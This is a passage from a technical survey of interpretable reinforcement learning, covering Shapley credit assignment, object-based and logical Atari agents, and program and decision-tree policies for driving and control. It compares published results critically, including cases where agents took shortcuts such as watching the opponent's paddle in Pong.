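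The thesis also tests whether the credits have a physical meaning. Wang guessed that an agent's credit would rise with its inverter's active power (the ordinary output from its solar panels) plus 0.01 times its reactive power. The correlations were:

| Network | SQDDPG, summer | SQDDPG, winter | SMFPPO, summer | SMFPPO, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 points | 0.812 | 0.579 | 0.513 | 0.247 |
| 141 points | 0.591 | 0.585 | 0.325 | 0.203 |
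| 322 points | −0.757 | −0.375 | 0.175 | 0.072 |

On the largest network, SQDDPG's correlation is negative, so an engineer who relied on the pattern from the smaller networks would interpret the credits in the opposite direction. Wang attributes this to how SQDDPG approximates marginal contributions. SMFPPO's correlations stay positive but become very weak.

Even the high correlations are hard to interpret. The agents control only reactive power, which has a weight of just 0.01 in the formula, while active power depends mainly on the sun. A correlation of 0.812 may therefore show mostly that agents with sunnier panels got more credit, whether or not they made better decisions.

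### Criticism and newer methods

Later researchers have focused on how hard these algorithms are to train. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) say in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* that SQDDPG's design seriously affects the speed and stability of training. If the algorithm misjudges an agent's contribution, that agent may get too little reward for a long time.

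Ding and colleagues' solution is to divide half of the team's value equally among the agents and the other half by Shapley's rule. In the two-agent example, each agent gets 2.5 from the equal split. Shapley's rule adds 3 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2, so their shares are 5.5 and 4.5. They report better results than leading algorithms on three sets of simulated control tasks. However, the equal split makes the credits less informative, because an agent that contributes nothing still gets a quarter of the value in a team of two.

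*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also calls the instability of Shapley-based algorithms "notorious" and attributes it to learning so many coalition values. Its method, like the one in *Shapley Machine* (2025), trains the shares to satisfy the properties that define the Shapley value instead of calculating them with Shapley's formula.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) approximates Shapley values for a system in which a planner directs several workers. Calculating every agent's full Shapley value would take too long, so the method removes one worker at a time and measures how much the result changes. This is the simpler rule that gave credits of 8 and 6 for a reward of 10. Such credits can show which workers the system depends on, but they no longer divide up the team's reward.

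## Object-based and logical agents for Atari games

Shapley credits describe what each agent contributed, but a neural network usually still computes the credits or chooses the moves. Other research tries to make the choice of moves readable by describing a game as a set of objects and applying rules to the relations between them.

The idea goes back to relational reinforcement learning. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) described states in first-order logic, a language for statements about objects. In a world of toy blocks, a state might be "on(a, b), on(b, floor), clear(a)", meaning that block a is on block b, b is on the floor, and nothing is on a. The agent learned a tree of tests on such statements, which gave a Q-value for each action. A rule like "if X is clear and X is on Y, move X to the floor" names no particular block, so the agent could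 apply what it learned with a few blocks to problems with more blocks. But the agent was given these facts directly, whereas an Atari game provides only a screen image.

### From the screen to a decision in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that choose each action in steps a person can inspect. In Pong, the simplest example, the agent moves a paddle up and down to return a ball to a computer-controlled opponent. The final score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21.

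The first step turns the screen into a list of objects. For Pong, the list contains the two paddles, the ball and the score displays, with each object's position, previous position, size and colour. SCoBots could use an image-recognition network for this step, but the experiments used OCAtari, a library that reads the objects from the emulated game's memory.

Next, fixed, hand-written functions compute relations such as the vertical distance between the ball and the agent's paddle, or the ball's velocity. Most of these functions apply to any game.

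A person can then delete whatever seems irrelevant, such as colours in Pong or the several joystick commands that do nothing useful there. Delfosse and colleagues call this pruning. Agents that receive this kind of help are called "guided" SCoBots.

In the last step, the agent uses the remaining numbers to choose an action. A small neural network first learns to play through PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Delfosse and colleagues then distil the network into a decision tree, which plays the game. In Skiing, for example, one tree steers right when the signed distance between the player and the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

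The tree relies on the relations more than the network does. Each test in the tree examines a single number, but checking whether the ball is above the paddle requires comparing two positions. Unless the distance between them is given as an input, the tree has to approximate the comparison with many separate tests. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine games, while the neural versions did noticeably worse on only one.

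Even with relations, the trees can be hard to follow. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) shows a SCoBots tree for Pong with about 30 tests. Some compare quantities with no obvious connection, such as the height of the agent's paddle and the horizontal position of the ball. Others make no difference because both answers lead to the same action. A person can trace any single decision through this tree but would struggle to describe the overall strategy.

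### The agent that watched its opponent

Tracing single decisions was enough to show that an unguided SCoBot placed its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

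To check the diagnosis, they made the opponent invisible but left it playing as before. A person who watches the ball would hardly notice the difference, but the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. So did ordinary deep agents trained on pixels, which suggests they had learned the same shortcut. Maps of the image areas that mattered to the deep agents had highlighted both paddles and the ball, so the agents had appeared to play sensibly.

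Deleting the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem. The resulting agents could play with or without a visible opponent. They scored 17.5 on the normal game, compared with 17.2 for unguided SCoBots and 16.4 for PPO, so ignoring the opponent did not lower the score. Hiding the opponent while training a deep agent might have worked too, but someone first had to know that this was necessary, which they could see from the tree.

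Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in a different kind of agent. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, they describe a Pong decision that was more sensitive to the position of the opponent's paddle than to that of the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues also used the readable relations to write extra rewards. Readable concepts made the rewards easier to write, but people could still choose the wrong ones. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. With an added reward for moving toward the joey, the agent completed the level. In Skiing, the first extra reward was for being close to the next pair of flags, and the agent stopped between the flags and stayed there, so they had to add a reward for speed.

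### Five other designs

**NUDGE** replaces the tree with weighted logical rules. Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. Each condition in a rule has a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so "the enemy is close" can be true to degree 0.9. For each rule, the agent multiplies together the rule's weight and the degrees of truth of all its conditions.

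Two rules from GetOut, a game in which the agent must fetch a key and reach a door, show how this works. The weights are the learned ones, and the degrees of truth are invented:

| Rule | Weight | Truth of conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump if an enemy is close | 0.574 | 0.9 | 0.52 |
| Go right if the agent has no key and the key is to the right | 0.291 | 1 | 0.29 |

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If these were the only two options, the agent would jump about 56% of the time.

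To find the rules, NUDGE starts with general ones and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the rules that agree best with a neural network already trained on the game, then adjusts the rules' weights by trial and error. This avoids testing every possible rule, but people still have to define the predicates, such as "close", and the agent can't express a strategy that needs a predicate nobody supplied.

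**INSIGHT**, the agent by Luo and colleagues, learns to find the objects itself. Existing image models first label the objects in about 10,000 frames, and a small network learns to predict their coordinates from the image. The policy scores each action using formulas built from sums, products, squares and cubes of these coordinates. A penalty on unnecessary terms keeps the formulas short.

Formulas alone explore poorly, so a neural network plays the game during training and the formulas learn to imitate it. The rewards also train the image network that produces the object coordinates. This made the coordinates more accurate for the objects that the policy used, but often less accurate for the rest. When Luo and colleagues froze the image network, performance fell on all five games they plotted.

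The formulas can still be long. Emunds and colleagues print an INSIGHT policy for Pong that has five formulas, the longest with more than 20 terms. INSIGHT uses the language model GPT-4 to explain such formulas in words. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified the influential variables correctly, but it got the motion of the agent's paddle wrong in one example. They didn't measure the quality of the explanations.

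**BlendRL** gives up full readability in exchange for quick reactions. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, argue that dodging a coconut or aiming a shot is very hard to write as logic, so they combine a rule-based policy with a neural one:

π = β π_neural + (1 − β) π_logic

Here π is the probability of each action, and β is the neural network's current share of control. A second set of rules determines β. In Kangaroo, the network gains control when a monkey or coconut is close, and the first set of rules gains it when nothing is nearby. If β = 0.8, and the network gives punching a probability of 0.9 while the first set of rules gives it 0, the agent punches with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

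A person can see which part is in control and read the rules for climbing ladders, but the network has the most control in dangerous situations, where an explanation would probably be most useful.

**GRAIL** (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) represents each spatial predicate as a small neural network, because predicates such as "left of" mean different things in different games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Skiing, the player has to know which side of a flag it is on before reaching the flag. Each network takes the position of one object relative to another and returns a degree of truth.

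An agent trained only on reward might swap the meanings of "left" and "right". To prevent this, a language model writes a rough definition of each predicate, and training penalises the agent for departing from it. The penalty can shrink over time so that the agent can adapt each predicate's meaning to the game.

The researchers tested this on a version of Kangaroo without enemies, with BlendRL's neural policy switched off:

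| Source of the predicates' meaning | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3,683 |
| Claude's definitions, adapted by GRAIL | 3,625 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, adapted by GRAIL | 3,540 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 |
| Claude's definitions, unchanged | 910 |

Both sources of information were necessary. Performance improved as the predicates' meanings moved away from the language model's definitions, but some meanings ended up wrong. In several cases, "left of ladder" was true for a ladder on a different platform. A rule can therefore look clear even though one of its predicates doesn't mean what a reader would expect. People can check for this using a heat map of each predicate, since each predicate depends on only two numbers.

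**NEXUS**, also from 2026, applies rules only to the choice of a goal. Emunds and colleagues train a separate neural network for each skill, with its own reward, and a "meta-policy" chooses between the skills at every step. Their rules for Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, fit in a few lines:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are on board, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
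3. Otherwise, if there is a diver to rescue, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

NUDGE's policy for the same game has 16 rules with 46 conditions. The researchers calculate that it needs about 24 checks per decision on average, compared with 3 for NEXUS. These figures measure how much a person has to read, but the two policies don't explain the same thing, because NUDGE's rules choose every movement while NEXUS's leave movements to neural networks. Emunds and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a user study for later.

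### Scores and baselines

In this table, the first figure in each pair is the transparent agent's score, and the second is that of the best neural baseline in the same comparison. The last column gives the number of separate training runs, or seeds.

| Agent | Games | Neural baselines | Selected scores | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | Asterix, Freeway, 3 custom games | DQN, PPO | Asterix 6,259; Freeway 21.4 | – |
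| SCoBots, guided | 9 Atari games | PPO | Kangaroo 4,050 / 790; Seaquest 2,411 / 837; Boxing 69 / 90 | 3 |
| INSIGHT | 9 Atari games, a driving simulator | Same network without formulas | Seaquest 2,666 / 1,805; Breakout 410 / 260; Q*bert 16,979 / 17,879 | 3 |
| BlendRL | Kangaroo, Seaquest, Donkey Kong | DQN, PPO | 474% / 98%; 95% / 61%; 48% / 28% of human level | – |
| GRAIL | Kangaroo, Seaquest, Skiing | PPO | Without enemies: Kangaroo 3,625 / 1,045; Seaquest 981 / 453 | 3 |
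| NEXUS, rules only | Kangaroo, Seaquest, 3 other Atari games, Crafter | PPO, PQN | Kangaroo 1,030 / 950; Seaquest 2,229 / 1,361 | 6 |

PQN is a recent, simplified relative of DQN, and Crafter is a survival game similar to Minecraft. Delfosse and colleagues describe NUDGE's score as better than DQN's on Asterix and similar on Freeway.

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable. For instance, NEXUS runs on a rewritten version of the games, and its baselines receive lists of objects instead of images. All of the six designs except INSIGHT come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt.

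The transparent agents usually match or beat their neural baselines, but they sometimes clearly lose. Delfosse and colleagues count Boxing among the games where SCoBots slightly outperform PPO, but only the unguided version did, scoring 97. The guided version scored 21 points lower than PPO. INSIGHT averaged slightly lower than its neural baseline on Q*bert and BeamRider, though the differences were well within the variation between runs.

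In tests by other researchers, NUDGE had the most trouble with Seaquest. Shindo and colleagues report a score slightly below random play, and Emunds and colleagues report 47 points, compared with about 68 for random play on the original game. Luo and colleagues also got very low scores from NUDGE on several games, but they had adapted its Asterix template to the other games. Their result therefore mainly shows how much NUDGE depends on predicates designed for each game.

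For comparison, Emunds and colleagues trained a version of NEXUS with a neural meta-policy instead of rules. On Seaquest, the two versions did about equally well, with the rule-based one scoring 2,229 and the neural one 2,101. On Kangaroo, the rule-based version scored 1,030 and the neural one 1,889, but the neural version's scores had a standard deviation of 1,771, so six runs aren't enough to show that the rule-based version is worse.

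Points don't always reflect how well an agent plays. In the full version of Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's definitions had the highest score, 8,155, but it reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest score, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers, whereas GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions did so about once per game.

Readable agents don't necessarily cope better with changes to a game. Emunds and colleagues compared scores on a version of Seaquest without enemies, which a person would find easier. PPO, PQN and SCoBots all scored 0. NEXUS with rules scored 9,417, because its rules switched the agent from fighting to going after the divers. BlendRL averaged 24,756, with a standard deviation larger than the average.

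### What people supply for each game

SCoBots, NUDGE and GRAIL used OCAtari to get nearly perfect object positions from the emulator's memory. BlendRL relies on a list of objects as well as the image, and NEXUS gets its list directly from its rewritten games. Of the six, only INSIGHT learned to find the objects from images in its main experiments.

Some of the agents tolerate errors in these positions. When Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of objects at random and shifted the rest by a few pixels, the neural versions of SCoBots learned about as well as they had without these errors on every game except Kangaroo. The researchers didn't report the same test for the decision trees.

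People also supply different knowledge for each game. For guided SCoBots, people choose which objects, relations and actions to keep, and sometimes write an extra reward. NUDGE needs predicates and a function that calculates the truth of each one, and its Atari scores come from a set of rules supervised by an expert. GRAIL learns what spatial predicates mean, but is given the predicates and the rules. INSIGHT needs the least, mainly frames from an agent that can already play the game.

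Language models now do some of this work. Shindo and colleagues report that GPT-4o wrote BlendRL's rules, predicates and truth functions, with NUDGE's rules as an example. However, the later *GRAIL* paper, which shares several authors with the BlendRL paper, describes those truth functions as hand-crafted by experts. For NEXUS, GPT-4o drafted the skills, rewards and rules for the Atari games, and the researchers then changed thresholds, reordered priorities and rebalanced rewards. Having to do this kind of preparation for every new game is one reason transparent designs tend to be limited to a single task.

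### Matching PPO is not matching the record

PPO is a reasonable baseline for checking whether a readable policy loses anything, because researchers can train both agents in the same way. It is a poor guide to the state of the art. Its scores also depend heavily on the test conditions, as Delfosse and colleagues' own results show. The last column has rounded scores for Agent57, the DeepMind agent from 2020:

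| Game | SCoBots, guided | PPO, newer conditions | PPO, older conditions | Human | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 | 21 |
| Asterix | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 | 991,000 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 | 24,000 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 | 1,000,000 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 | −4,200 |

SCoBots beat PPO on all five games under the newer conditions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. For this comparison, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO without reward clipping, a common technique that limits each reward to between −1 and 1. They describe the deep agents as slightly worse overall than in earlier work, but PPO's score on Kangaroo was 94% lower than under the older conditions. This shows that a win over PPO can depend on which version of PPO the researchers choose. It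 doesn't prove that PPO is better, because SCoBots might also have scored differently under the older conditions.

Scores expressed as a percentage of human level, where random play is 0 and a human player is 100, can hide a similar problem. In Shindo and colleagues' table, BlendRL reaches 95% on Seaquest and INSIGHT reaches 58%. But INSIGHT's published score of 2,666 is only 13% of human level if the human score is 20,182, as in both the INSIGHT and SCoBots papers. Shindo and colleagues therefore seem to have used a human score of about 4,500. By this estimate, BlendRL scored roughly 4,300 points, which is 21% of human level under the higher human score. The same calculation for Kangaroo gives BlendRL about 12,700 points, close to PPO's score under the older conditions.

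The records are far higher on most of these games. Agent57 scored about 200 times as much as guided SCoBots on Asterix and about 400 times as much on Seaquest. Since a record can only rise, the gap today is at least this large. Pong scores don't distinguish good agents from the best ones, because agents have long scored close to the maximum of 21.

A readable agent can sometimes beat a very strong opaque one, as happened on Skiing. MuZero, the DeepMind agent that scored much higher on Ms. Pac-Man, scored about −30,000 on Skiing, worse than random play. Guided SCoBots did far better, but they received extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags. Unguided SCoBots did no better than PPO.

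Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to beat the human score on every game in the standard set, about 4,000 times as many as SCoBots used, and it played without randomly repeated actions. The comparison with Agent57 therefore doesn't fairly measure how much transparency reduces performance. A transparent agent might improve a lot with that much training, or its rules might stop it from improving long before then. The experiments with INSIGHT and NEXUS, which compare readable and neural policies under the same conditions, suggest that readability reduces performance only slightly when training is short and scores are modest.

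## Programs, formulas and decision trees for driving and control

An Atari agent has to find the objects on a screen before it can apply rules to them. In many driving and control tasks, sensors already provide a short list of numbers, such as a car's speed or a pole's angle. The whole policy can then be a program, a formula or a small decision tree, and a person can work out its next action by hand.

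### A program that drives a racing car

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained readable driving policies for TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. They used its practice mode, which leaves out decisions such as when to stop for fuel. The agent receives readings from 29 sensors and controls the steering and acceleration.

The programs use PID controllers, a standard engineering tool for keeping a quantity near a target. A PID controller adds up three terms: one for the current error, one for the errors over recent readings, and one for how fast the reading is changing. This is the steering program for a track called Aalborg:

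steering = 0.97 × (0 − p) + 0.05 × (sum of the last five values of 0 − p) + 49.98 × (previous p − p)

Here p is the car's position relative to the centre line, positive on one side and negative on the other.

Suppose the car is drifting outward and the last five readings of p were 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. The terms are then −0.10, −0.02 and −0.50, which add up to −0.62, so the program steers firmly back toward the centre. If the readings had instead fallen from 0.14 to 0.10, the last term would be +0.50 and the total +0.37. The car is already returning, so the program steers slightly the other way to avoid overshooting.

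The acceleration program has the same form, with engine speed in place of position. Its target is 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The position sensor runs from −1 to 1, so if that range covers the track, the higher target applies in a strip a thousandth as wide as the track. The program therefore aims for nearly the same engine speed everywhere, and it has no test for an approaching bend. A person can see this by reading three lines of code, though Verma and colleagues didn't test that with readers.

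### How a neural driver guides the search

Verma and colleagues first trained a neural driver with DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. They also wrote a "sketch", a grammar that allows only PID controllers and if-then tests for switching between them. The search then works as follows:

1. The neural driver completes a lap, and the algorithm records its sensor readings and actions.
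2. The algorithm generates programs that fit the sketch, adjusts their numbers to imitate the neural driver, and keeps the one that earns the most reward.
3. This program drives a lap itself. The neural driver supplies the action it would have taken at each point, and the algorithm adds these examples to its data.
4. The algorithm tries similar programs and keeps the one that best matches the neural driver on all the data. It repeats the last two steps until the reward stops improving.

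Imitation makes the search easier because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. The lap times show how much each part of the method contributed:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural driver | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without if-then tests | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program without a neural guide | 2:07.09 | None in 12 hours |
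| Program without step 3 | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |
| Program without the sketch | None in 12 hours | None in 12 hours |

The program took 13% longer than the neural driver on the easier track and 45% longer on Aalborg. Verma and colleagues say their programs don't perform as well as the networks.

The programs' steering was also much smoother, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the easier track, compared with 0.60 for the neural driver. When Verma and colleagues blocked two important sensors half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the neural driver drove 21. The program completed all four tracks it hadn't trained on, whereas the neural driver crashed on every one.

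### Whether programs generalise better than networks

Many researchers took such results as evidence that programs generalise better than neural networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suggested a simpler explanation for the TORCS results: the programs handled sharper bends because they drove more slowly.

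To test this, they changed the reward. For a car moving forward, the formula simplifies to:

reward = V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|)

V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. Driving faster increases the reward only while the part in brackets is positive. In the original reward, β = 1, so a car on the centre line gets more reward for driving faster at any angle below 45 degrees. Rajabpour and colleagues set β to 0.5, which lowers the limit to about 27 degrees.

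The table's results for the original networks and the programs come from Verma and colleagues. Each group of three tracks starts with the training track, and G-Track-1 is another name for CG-Speedway-1.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
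| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

So a neural driver can transfer to new tracks if its reward encourages caution. After training on Aalborg, the cautious networks were faster than the program on all three tracks. But most of the networks never learned to complete their training track, and only four models were behind the perfect transfer from Aalborg. The evidence for the program is also limited, because it comes from three runs. The follow-up paper, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), used 25 runs and noted that TORCS can give different results even with the same random seed.

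Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that faster programs, if the search found them, would also fail to transfer. This is consistent with the acceleration program, whose nearly constant target makes it drive cautiously whether or not the reward encourages caution.

Rajabpour and colleagues found a different explanation in Karel, a set of tasks for a simple robot on a grid. Earlier researchers had trained agents on small grids and tested them on 100 by 100 grids. On two tasks, networks that received the whole grid as input dropped from perfect scores to zero, while the programs stayed perfect. But the programs used only a few local facts, such as whether the square ahead was clear. When Rajabpour and colleagues gave a small network the same kind of facts, plus its own last action, it got perfect scores on four of the five tasks on the large grid, compared with two for the programs. Both failed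 almost completely on the fifth.

Neither the programs nor the networks generalised reliably in a parking task, where a car has to leave a tight space. The gap was smaller in testing than in training. Of the 30 programs, 2 solved all 100 test cases, while none of the 15 networks did. The networks' average success rate was slightly higher, at 18% compared with 16% for the programs.

Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to do better when a task requires an organised memory, such as a list of places left to explore. Their example is a sparse maze, where a program written by a language model solved every test and the networks mostly failed. But the program could read the position of every wall, although the task is meant for an agent that sees only nearby squares.

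### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree can agree with a network on almost every example and still perform terribly. Suppose the robot's floor has two rows of 100 squares, with the charger in the upper right corner and the hole in the lower right one. A trained network moves the robot up from the lower left corner and then right 99 times, which gives the tree 100 examples to imitate. The simplest tree, "always go right", agrees with 99 of them, but it takes the robot along the bottom row into the hole.

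Its only mistake is the first move. The robot stays in the lower row, where the network never took it, and continues right until it falls into the hole. The examples didn't show this danger because they included only one square from the lower row.

An algorithm called DAgger solves the problem by collecting examples from the student's own attempts. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how it repeatedly runs the current policy and trains a new one on all the data so far. The network, acting as teacher, supplies the correct action for each state. In the example, the failed run adds 99 squares from the lower row. If the network's action is "up" for each, a tree with one test fits all the data: "If you are in the lower row, go up; otherwise, go right." Step 3 of the search for racing programs works the same way, and no program completed a lap without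 it.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, improved on DAgger with an algorithm called VIPER. It gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the reward the teacher expects from s and min Q(s, a) is the Q-value of the worst action there. On the original six-square floor, the weight is 9 − (−10) = 19 next to the hole, but only 8.1 − 7.3 = 0.8 in the lower left corner. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to these weights, so a small tree is more likely to choose the right action in dangerous states.

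Bastani and colleagues also show that a policy that agrees with the teacher more often can earn less reward. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best exit is one square before the left end, and the right end has a slightly smaller reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in every state on its way except one, but misses the exit and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing almost everywhere.

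The weighting makes the tree much smaller in Atari Pong. The teacher was a DQN that played from images, while the trees received a few numbers describing the ball and paddle. VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions combined) to reach the maximum score of 21, and DAgger's needed 7,967.

A person couldn't easily understand a tree with 769 nodes, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could verify. For a simplified version of Pong, they extracted a tree with 31 nodes that scored perfectly in trial games. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. The researchers added one test to the tree, and the program proved that the new version never loses.

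Dispoto and colleagues point out that DAgger and VIPER need to query a teacher throughout training. Their method instead fits a linear policy to a fixed set of recorded examples and gives more weight to important decisions. In trading, for example, whether to buy usually makes little difference, but a few large price changes can determine the profit.

### Searching for formulas and rules

A formula can describe smooth control more compactly than a tree can. For example, a controller balancing a pole on a moving cart might set the force to 10 × angle + 2 × rotation speed. A tree would have to approximate this with many fixed force values.

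*Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) uses a neural network to write such formulas. The network produces a formula one symbol at a time, the formula acts as the policy for the task, and its reward trains the network to produce better ones. The finished policy is only the formula. Across eight environments, the formulas beat seven deep reinforcement learning algorithms on average rank and average normalised reward. This is strong evidence that a short policy can match good opaque ones on control tasks, although these averages don't show that the formulas won on every task.

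*BASIL* instead evolves ordered lists of if-then rules. It starts with 200 random lists, tests each one in the task, and subtracts a penalty from its score for every condition. It creates the next generation by randomly changing the best lists and combining their rules. It also keeps an archive of good lists with different lengths and thresholds, so that the search doesn't settle on one kind of solution too early.

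For CartPole, the pole-balancing task, it found one rule: push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its rotation speed is above −0.30, and otherwise push left. The rule earned the maximum score of 500.

The rules for MountainCar are longer. In this task, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb the hill:

1. If the velocity is above 0, push right.
2. Otherwise, if the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, push left.
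3. Otherwise, if the position is above 0.30, push right.
4. Otherwise, if the position is below 0.60, push left.
5. Otherwise, if the velocity is above −0.03, push right.
6. Otherwise, push left.

The last two lines can never apply, because every position is either above 0.30 or below 0.60. The simulator limits the car's speed to 0.07, so the second rule already covers almost every case in which the third could apply. In practice, the whole list means "push in the direction the car is moving". The rules for Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, also contain a condition that appears twice and a final rule that chooses the same action as the default.

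These lists are readable, but some of their rules serve no purpose, and a reader could waste time looking for one. The paper itself describes each Acrobot rule as a distinct kind of behaviour.

Rules can also predict Q-values instead of choosing actions directly. In *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give each action its own set of weighted rules. The agent calculates an action's Q-value by adding up the weights of the rules whose conditions are true, then picks the action with the highest total. Training repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight and looks for a better one. They report that this matched or beat DQN, A2C and PPO on seven classic environments.

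### Training a tree directly

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work for an ordinary decision tree. If a test checks whether the speed is above 0.5 and the speed is 0.3, moving the threshold to 0.49 doesn't change the answer, so the training algorithm gets no information about which way to move it.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SYMPOL that gets around this. SYMPOL subtracts the threshold from the speed, which gives −0.2, and uses a smooth curve to turn this into 0.45. To choose an action, it rounds 0.45 down to 0, meaning "no". To learn, it uses the curve's slope at that point, about 0.25, as if the rounding had not happened. The tree therefore gives yes-or-no answers throughout training,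 but the algorithm can still estimate how to adjust it.

SYMPOL combines this with PPO. A neural network estimates the value of each state during training, but only the tree chooses actions. The trees averaged about 50 nodes after the researchers removed redundant branches.

Marton and colleagues say that training a tree directly prevents "information loss", the difference between the policy that the algorithm optimises and the tree that people read. Distillation does reduce performance, as the results below show. But when a distilled tree replaces the network, the tree is the policy that acts, so people who read it aren't misled.

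One of their trees revealed a flaw that the score did not show. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. But the tree never checked for the goal; it only followed the wall and avoided the lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did neural agents. They then trained a new tree with random positions, and it learned to recognise the goal.

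### Results on control tasks

The table compares readable policies with the neural policies from the same papers. Higher scores are better. "Program" means the kind that Verma and colleagues searched for. The size given for SYMPOL is an average across tasks.

| Task | Readable policy | Size | Score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, maximum 200 | Program | – | 183 | 198 |
| CartPole, maximum 200 | VIPER | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
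| CartPole, maximum 500 | SYMPOL | 50 nodes | 500 | 500 |
| CartPole, maximum 500 | BASIL | 1 rule | 500 | 500 |
| MountainCar | Program | – | −108 | −85 |
| MountainCar | BASIL | 5 rules | −89 | −108 |
| MountainCar, continuous | SYMPOL | 50 nodes | 94 | 95 |
| Acrobot | Program | – | −84 | −63 |
| Acrobot | SYMPOL | 50 nodes | −80 | −72 |
| Acrobot | BASIL | 3 rules | −75 | −94 |
| Pendulum | SYMPOL | 50 nodes | −323 | −191 |
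| LunarLander | SYMPOL | 50 nodes | −57 | 241 |
| Half-cheetah | VIPER | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Small policies clearly match neural ones on CartPole, but CartPole is a weak test because VIPER's decision tree got the maximum score with only one split. Small policies also do well on MountainCar, where pushing in the direction of motion is nearly enough to solve the task.

The DQN baseline that BASIL beat on MountainCar and Acrobot was weak. It scored −108 and −94, while Verma and colleagues' neural policies scored −85 and −63, better than BASIL's rules. The DQN's training seems to have stopped soon after it passed the required score of −110 on MountainCar, so more training might have helped. BASIL's scores also come from typical runs, with no measure of how much the results varied, whereas Marton and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested it on five episodes each time.

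The gap is much larger on LunarLander, where SYMPOL's tree scored −57 and the neural policy scored 241. Much of the difference is probably because a safe landing depends on how height, speed and tilt combine, while each test in an ordinary tree uses only one number. Marton and colleagues say that such trees may not be ideal for physical tasks. On some grid tasks, where the inputs are categories such as "wall" or "lava", their trees matched or beat the neural policies.

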